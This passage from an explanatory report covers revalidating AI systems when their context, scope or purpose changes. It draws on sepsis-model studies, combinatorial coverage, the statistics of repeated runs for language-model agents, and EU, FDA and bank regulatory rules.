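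Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic had miscalculated. He explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in. The hospital and the definition of success were both different, so the gap comes partly from a change in context and partly from a change in purpose. A score that rises once the doctor has ordered antibiotics may agree well with the billing codes, but it is useless as an early warning. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when given only data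 from before any tests or treatment.

#### The pandemic

COVID-19 changed the context in which hospitals used a sepsis model, although the model stayed the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained.

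Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which cut the number of patients from 10,159 to 6,634. Even with the same 953 alerts a day, the share would have reached 14%. But alerts also rose to 1,363 a day. The researchers didn't measure whether these alerts were accurate. They point out that even accurate ones might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

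#### The second version

Epic released a new kind of model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It beat the first version everywhere, but its performance varied a lot:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
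|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

At these thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert only at Michigan, so a test case with "alert" as its expected output would be wrong at the other sites. The last row counts patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of evaluation, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores that early, so the AUCs leave out some of the fastest cases, which at Michigan were almost a third of the total.

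The number of alerts staff must check also depends on what the hospital uses the same scores for. Staff would have to check 4 to 8 alerts for each true case to put patients on a watch list for their whole stay, but 24 to 69 to find patients who will develop sepsis within four hours.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, help to separate context from purpose. They kept the patients and the model fixed and changed only the definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under one common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Wong, Currey and colleagues had used one definition at different hospitals and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. In these studies, changing the definition mattered about as much as changing the hospital. The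 comparison is imperfect because each of the four health systems had tuned its own copy of the model.

In the data from Dutta and colleagues, the AUC under the research definition was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 with the scope narrowed to patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from there, and hardly any of them had sepsis. A hospital that wants to screen only admitted patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

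It is still unclear how much the new model depends on doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC under the research definition fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a much smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they used only scores up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Both results are well above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. But they apply only to the new model, and in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

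### One model, different users

Zhao argues that a language model has no single reliability, because reliability depends on who uses the model and what they need from it. Two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because one often hits a fault that the other rarely does. They may also define failure differently. A cautious user may want the model to decline when unsure, while another counts every refusal as a failure.

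The number of faults that edge-case testing finds is a poor guide to how often a given user will run into one. A 1984 study of nine IBM software products found that about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

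Zhao's example for language models is GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine tenths of a user's questions resemble the first set, the model will get about 87% of them right. If the proportions are reversed, it will get about 59%. This reweighting has the same weakness as the one for the clinic. Zhao also cites an experiment on Llama 2, another older model, in which changing only the layout of a prompt moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two users with the same mix of questions could therefore get different results if they format their prompts differently.

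Zhao would keep general scores but add narrow claims, each about particular users and conditions of use. In one invented example, a company accepts a customer-support model that answers billing disputes only if the tester is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure. An estimate of 1.8% with an upper confidence limit of 2.9% isn't good enough. The claim also specifies the version of the service and the changes that would require a new assessment.

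The practical objection is the amount of testing required. To bring that upper limit below 2.5%, the tester would need something like 25 failures in 1,400 independent conversations. Testing 20 groups of customers would take 28,000 conversations, and somebody has to judge how serious each mistake is. Zhao suggests borrowing information between similar groups, which would help, and accepts that for some small groups the evidence won't support a claim. Nobody has tested the whole method yet. It is also a method for assessing reliability, and a low average failure rate doesn't show that a system is safe, particularly against attackers who choose their inputs.

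### Robust against what?

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that "this system is robust" is an incomplete statement until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and what might disturb it. The answers depend on the use, the data and the model. For example, a filter that keeps harmful videos away from children should block a few good videos rather than let a bad one through. A shop may accept many false alarms from a system that detects shoplifters.

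Two studies tested neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, the network looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and the researchers attacked it with six methods of altering the images. In the other, the network learned to recognise signs of tuberculosis from chest X-rays taken in Shenzhen, and the researchers tried it on X-rays from the United States. If a network passed one of these tests, a hospital would learn very little about whether it could pass the other.

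The two research teams in this comparison chose different tests, but the systems may not have needed different ones. Someone could tamper with a chest X-ray, and a tissue slide from a new laboratory can look different, so a careful hospital might want both tests for both systems. Even a system that passed both would have been shown to be robust only to the attacks and populations tested.

The certification company TÜV Austria first requires a precise statistical definition of where an AI system will be used (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*). Its auditors then set minimum performance levels according to the risk and test the system on independent samples from that domain. Common faults they found in practice included poorly defined domains and a lack of checks for drift, which is gradual change in the data. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether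 a new clinic, for example, is inside the tested domain.

### Are general-purpose models tested broadly enough?

A defender of general-purpose models could argue that this applies only to narrow tools, because almost any new use of a general-purpose model resembles something its developer has already tested. A sepsis model draws on data from a few kinds of hospital, but developers test a large language model on thousands of tasks in many languages. OpenAI has also forecast most rates of misbehaviour fairly well by replaying real conversations.

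A broad test is less likely to omit a whole class of inputs, but a hospital can't learn from it how often each class will occur there. An average over all traffic also reveals little about a small group. For example, the triage tool's mistakes on cold patients weren't visible in its overall accuracy.

A hospital rarely uses a model on its own. It adds instructions, documents for the model to search, and filters, all of which Zhao counts as part of the system under test. The developer's results therefore come from a different configuration. Broader testing also can't determine what counts as a failure, because that depends on how the output is used. A summary that leaves out a patient's allergy may be fine for a billing clerk but dangerous for an anaesthetist.

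The case for reusing old test results is stronger when they are used to compare models. If one model fails less often than another in every class of input, it will fail less often overall under any mix of those classes, so a buyer doesn't need to know the mix to choose between them. This is true only if the classes cover the new use and the failure rates within them stay the same. The sepsis models fit this pattern, at least with local tuning. The second version beat the first at all four health systems, although its AUC at one system did not predict its exact AUC at another.

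## Deciding which tests to run again

Suppose the invented triage tool has passed 2,000 tests on adults, and the hospital now wants to use it on children. A computer could run all 2,000 again in seconds, but testers would learn almost nothing about children from them. A more useful review has six steps:

1. Record the range and the assumptions behind each old test.
2. Classify the change.
3. Recompute the highest and lowest values.
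4. List the input combinations that occur in the new setting but in no old test.
5. Recheck every group, including new ones.
6. Mark each old result as kept, recalculated or void.

### From adults to children

The easiest time to record what a test depends on is when writing it. A test that expects "see at once" for an oxygen reading of 84% depends on three facts outside the test: doctors who treat adults chose the expected queue, a finger clip took the reading, and a nurse checks what the tool decides. Unless someone records these facts, nobody will notice when one stops being true.

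Suppose the vendor adds a separate model for patients under 18 without changing the adult model. The hospital would probably call this a change of scope, but it also changes the context, because the mix of patients is different, and the system's nature, because new code uses each patient's age to select a model. The purpose may change too, if a two-hour wait is acceptable for an adult in the "can wait" queue but not for a baby.

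The hospital can check that the adult model is unchanged by running the old and new versions on all 553,213 adult combinations of age, temperature and oxygen and comparing the queues. This takes about nine minutes at a thousand runs a second. If even one queue differs, the old results for adults are void until someone explains the difference.

The lowest age is now 0 days instead of 18 years, and the tool needs babies' ages in days. Software could now confuse the units and treat a 30-day-old as a 30-year-old. The range also contains new boundaries. One is the 18th birthday, when one model replaces the other. Another comes from the hospital's (invented) rule that 38 °C is an emergency in babies under 90 days, so testers should try 37.9 °C and 38.0 °C at 89 and 90 days.

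Some values that were extreme in earlier tests may also be normal in a new setting. A healthy baby's oxygen level can be near 60% one minute after birth and take about ten minutes to reach 85% or more, so a reading of 75% may be normal for a baby just born in an ambulance.

The most dangerous case involves the old database that shortens an age of 104 to 4. When the tool accepted only adults, it rejected an age of 4 and called the nurse. Now it accepts the 4 and assesses a very old patient by a small child's standards. Nobody changed the database or the adult model, but widening the age limits removed the check that caught this error.

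### Combinations the old tests lack

*Combinatorial coverage difference* puts a number on the fourth step. The tester lists every pair of conditions that occurs in the new setting, then calculates

coverage difference = pairs that no old test contains ÷ all pairs in the new setting

The result is 0 if the old tests contain every pair and 1 if they contain none. The formula also works for combinations of three or more conditions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) uses it to compare a model's training data with the data it receives later, but the arithmetic is the same for tests.

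Here is a small example for the triage tool:

| | Age group | Temperature | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test 1 | Adult | Normal | Normal |
| Old test 2 | Adult | Fever | Low |
| Old test 3 | Adult | Cold | Normal |
| Old test 4 | Very old | Fever | Normal |
| Old test 5 | Very old | Normal | Low |
| New patient 1 | Newborn | Fever | Normal |
| New patient 2 | Newborn | Cold | Low |
| New patient 3 | Child | Fever | Low |
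| New patient 4 | Child | Normal | Normal |

The four new patients' data contain 12 different pairs, and the old tests lack nine of them, so the coverage difference is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. Eight of the nine involve a newborn or a child, so the hospital could have predicted them. The ninth is a low temperature with low oxygen, which is missing from the adult tests too. The hospital has therefore been using the tool on adults with this combination, such as people pulled out of rivers, without having tested it.

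If the tester left age out, only four pairs would remain and the coverage difference would fall to 0.25. The list of missing pairs is more useful than this number, because the number depends so much on which conditions the tester counts.

Gaps like this are common. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) cites an analysis of tests that engineers wrote by hand for the train maker Bombardier Transportation. On average, the tests covered 78.6% of pairs, 57% of three-way combinations and 13% of six-way combinations.

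#### Does the measure predict failures?

One encouraging result comes from models that detect aircraft in satellite images. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, report that a model trained on Southern California lost accuracy in Northern California, while a model trained on the north lost none in the south. The southern model had the larger training set, with 21,151 images against 10,849, according to Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*. Coverage fits the result, since the northern images covered more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs. But a single comparison of two datasets can't show how often coverage would correctly predict a loss of accuracy.

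In an earlier experiment, Cody and colleagues trained a network to read upright handwritten digits, then tested it on rotated ones. They counted an image as uncovered if it had at least one pair of conditions that was missing from the upright images.

| Rotation | Coverage difference | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.07 | 95% | 96% | 81% |
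| 30° | 0.05 | 75% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 0.10 | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 0.09 | 17% | 21% | 9% |

The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, so the method is good at picking out hard cases. But the coverage difference hardly changed while accuracy fell sharply. The reverse measure, the share of pairs in the upright images that the rotated ones lacked, rose steadily. At 90°, the network got even most of the covered images wrong. A low coverage difference is therefore not a good reason for a hospital to skip tests.

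The measure also doesn't account for frequency, so one cold newborn among 2,000 tests counts as much as 500 cold newborns would. In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (*Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, 2025) found that skewed data can raise or lower a model's performance, and that adding more data may not help.

Lanus and Freeman describe how to find out which conditions are worth counting by training a model without one combination of them at a time and checking whether it does worse on that combination. For the satellite images, landscape type and hour of day mattered, but maximum camera angle didn't. A hospital that buys a finished model can't do this and has to rely on its doctors' judgement.

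### New groups, old groups and the final marks

Newborns, infants and older children are obvious new groups to check, but children with heart defects are easier to miss. Some of them live with oxygen levels around 80%, so the tool might send them to "see at once" on every visit. Testers also need to remeasure how skin colour affects oxygen readings, because a baby's sensor often goes on the foot.

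The effect on adults needs checking again, even though the tool treats them exactly as before, because they share nurses with the children. If many feverish babies go to "see at once", an 85-year-old in the next queue may wait longer.

Small groups are hard to test. By the rule of three, the hospital needs to test the tool on about 300 urgent newborn cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. If the hospital treats 40 a year, that will take seven and a half years. It could pool records with other hospitals or have the tool decline patients younger than 90 days.

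The marks might then look like this:

| Old result | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An adult with 84% oxygen goes to "see at once" | Kept | Both versions choose the same queue for every adult combination |
| The tool declines a 17-year-old | Void | It should now choose a queue |
| The tool declines a patient whose age arrives as 4 | Void | It now accepts the 4, even if the patient is 104 |
| Overall accuracy is 97.7% | Recalculated | The average needs reweighting, once someone has measured accuracy for children |
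| Urgent patients over 85 are seen in time | Void | They now compete with children for the same nurses |

A void result isn't a failed test. It means that the hospital no longer has evidence either way.

### When the same test passes and fails

The triage tool always assigns the same readings to the same queue, but the hospital's hypothetical appointment-booking agent runs on a language model, so it can pass a test and later fail the same one.

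Suppose the agent passes a test 90% of the time. If a tester runs the test once on the old version and once on the new one, and the pass rate hasn't changed, there is still a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the old version passes and the new one fails. If the new version's pass rate has dropped to 80%, it will still pass a single run four times out of five.

This makes some reported regressions hard to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed something, but ordinary variation could also have produced this result.

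The variation can also come from the tester. *ARIA* (2026) uses an AI agent to test the screens and controls in cars. It repeated six scenarios five times each under identical conditions. Three gave the same outcome every time, while in the other three, some runs ended in an error before the agent reached a verdict. Even five matching outcomes are weak evidence of stability, because a scenario that gives its usual outcome 87% of the time will give it in all five runs about half the time.

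#### How many runs it takes

Bhardwaj, whose AgentAssay framework also supplied the definition of boundary coverage, gives a standard formula for the number of runs. If the old version passes with probability *p* and the new one with probability *q*, each version needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)] ÷ (p - q)²

The two constants limit false alarms to 5% and give a 90% chance of detecting a real drop.

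| Old pass rate | New pass rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 19 |
| 90% | 70% | 65 |
| 90% | 80% | 215 |
| 90% | 85% | 746 |
| 99% | 98% | 2,527 |

Bhardwaj says it takes about 100 runs to detect a ten-point drop. That is about right for comparing the new version with a fixed standard of 90%. But if the tester has to measure both versions, 100 runs of each would detect a drop from 90% to 80% only about 64% of the time.

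AgentAssay allows a third verdict, "inconclusive". Suppose the agent must pass at least 85% of the time and passes 45 of 50 runs. The measured rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the tester can't tell whether the agent meets the standard. Under Bhardwaj's rules, a person then decides whether to release the agent.

Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. With 50 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. AgentAssay corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing regression tests for language-model systems, instead checks for drops in performance within *slices*, which are groups of related cases on which the model should do uniformly well or badly. A slice provides more evidence than a single case, and its results are less likely to hide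 a group of failures than an overall average is.

#### How AgentAssay saves runs

AgentAssay's main saving comes from the *sequential probability ratio test*, which stops testing as soon as the evidence is clear. To distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, the tester keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each pass lowers it by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693. Each change is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability at 80% to its probability at 90%. The agent passes if the score reaches -2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89, so 20 passes or five failures in a row at the start are enough to end the test.

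In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method stopped after 22 runs on average instead of 100, a 78% reduction. But the agents passed every run, and Bhardwaj introduced no faults for the method to find. According to the paper's formula, the method needs about 54 runs on average for an agent that passes 90% of the time, and about the same for one that has dropped to 80%, so the reduction in those cases is closer to half.

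AgentAssay can also turn each run into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers describing, for example, the tools the agent used and the length of its answer. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, compared with 0% for pass/fail testing. No pass rate had dropped, so pass/fail testing had no loss of quality to detect. A changed fingerprint is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the agent got worse, since a longer answer may be just as good.

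The largest reported saving is 100%, from analysing stored records of old runs. As acknowledged in the paper, this can't work for a new version, because it has no stored runs. Testers can still reuse the old version's records, which halves the number of new runs.

### Comparing two versions back to back

In *back-to-back testing*, testers give both versions the same inputs and look at where their outputs differ. Australia's government standard recommends it in Statement 30, which describes traditional regression testing as insufficient for AI. The standard also suggests comparing versions in live use and checking for any loss of accuracy or fairness.

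Suppose the vendor later replaces the adult model, and the hospital runs both versions on 10,000 past patients:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 |

If both versions make the same mistake about the 90 patients in the last cell, they disagree about only 170. Doctors can review those 170 cases instead of all 10,000, and will find that the new version is right in 110 and the old one in 60, a split too uneven to be luck. But they will miss the 90 shared mistakes. The 60 patients who now get a worse answer are also worth checking, because if most of them are over 85, the hospital may prefer to keep the old version.

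The old version of the tool didn't assess children, so there are no earlier results to compare with. The hospital can instead run the new model alongside the nurses for a few months, without showing them its output, and compare its decisions with theirs. Because the nurses don't see the output, the model's mistakes can't hurt anyone, but the trial also can't show whether nurses will catch those mistakes once they can see its advice.

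### What the law counts as a new use

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

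If the triage tool's instructions say "adults only", extending it to children would almost certainly count as a substantial modification. Unless the instructions rule it out, moving the tool to a rural clinic probably wouldn't count, even though the tool could fail about five times as often there. A hospital that makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of a provider.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act on July 8, postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and national preparations. High-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists individually, including emergency patient triage. They start on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The Commission may limit some duties for those products where other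 EU law gives equal protection.

Most high-risk systems on the market before the start date remain exempt until their design changes significantly. That gives vendors a reason to leave an old design alone, even when they could improve it.

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new clearance from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

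A plan might cover retraining the adult model on new records every six months, but probably not extending it to newborns, because the device has to stay within its intended use. The plan helps with testing because the manufacturer has to set the pass criteria before it sees the results.

US banks have only guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the well-known 2011 version on April 17. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded earlier guidance the same day in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

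The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks that extend a model beyond its original application to consider additional analysis and review their existing controls. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring this advice, but they can act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a bank's chatbot.

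| | What triggers a review | Would adding children count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Substantial modification, including a changed intended purpose | Almost certainly, if the instructions say adults only | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA | A significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | Very likely | Applies now |
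| US bank guidance | Use beyond the original application | The equivalent for a bank would, such as using a mortgage model for business loans | Applies now, but not enforceable |

### Run everything again, or choose?

Running every test again makes sense when runs are cheap and a program can score the results. The triage tool's 553,213 adult combinations meet both conditions. For an agent, Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 tests 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per complex run. Doctors' time can be even scarcer, so it makes sense to repeat every automatic test but only selected tests that need a panel of doctors.

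To choose tests safely, testers need to know what a change can affect. In ordinary code, they can often trace which tests run the altered lines. Retraining a model could alter any of its outputs, so every test of that model should run again. If only the context of use changes, the model still gives the same output for each input, so testers can concentrate on the inputs that have become more common.

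*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers keep a small, fixed set of tests built from core tasks and past failures. The tests run automatically when the model version, the prompts, the search ranking or much of the document collection changes. The new answers don't have to match the old text, but they mustn't contain new factual errors or weaker refusals. Because only changes to the system trigger the tests, they wouldn't run automatically if a hospital started using an unchanged system on children.

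Testers can check whether a smaller set is good enough by occasionally running the full set and counting the failures the smaller one misses. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, evaluates smaller sets by the failures they expose, because higher coverage doesn't always mean finding more faults. A smaller set that exposes 34 of the full set's 40 failures catches 85% of them, but it may not be good enough if all six it misses involve newborns.

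### Small changes that add up

Several updates that each look harmless can together do damage that nobody would have approved in a single update. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) compares each new version of a language-model application with the latest baseline and blocks it if its scores fall too far. This works well against sudden damage. When researchers removed key safety rules, the share of answers that followed policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of support tickets and 93 on another, and the change failed the check on both. A subtler change also failed on both sets, although the share of answers that followed policy fell by only two points on one of them, or about one ticket in 60.

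However, comparing each new version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. Suppose a hospital allows its booking agent's pass rate to drop by one point per update. Over ten updates, the rate could fall from 99% to 89% without any update being rejected. Testers can catch this by also comparing each new version with the last one that went through full testing. This comparison takes fewer runs because larger drops are easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98% takes 2,527 runs per version, but detecting a fall from 99% to 89% takes only 93.

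Small changes in scope can add up in the same way. A hospital could lower a tool's minimum patient age from 18 to 16, then to 14, and eventually include newborns without any single change looking major. Measuring the difference in coverage between each step and the original adult tests would show how far the tool's scope had moved.

The FDA asks manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version it last cleared, so that small changes spread over several updates are assessed together. The AI Act also measures a change against the original assessment, but its definition refers to "a change" and includes no rule for adding several together. The bank guidance suggests monitoring models that a bank considers unimportant, in case wider use makes them important.

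Organisations should also schedule a full retest even if they know of no changes. A provider can update a model without announcing it, and the mix of patients can change while the software stays the same.
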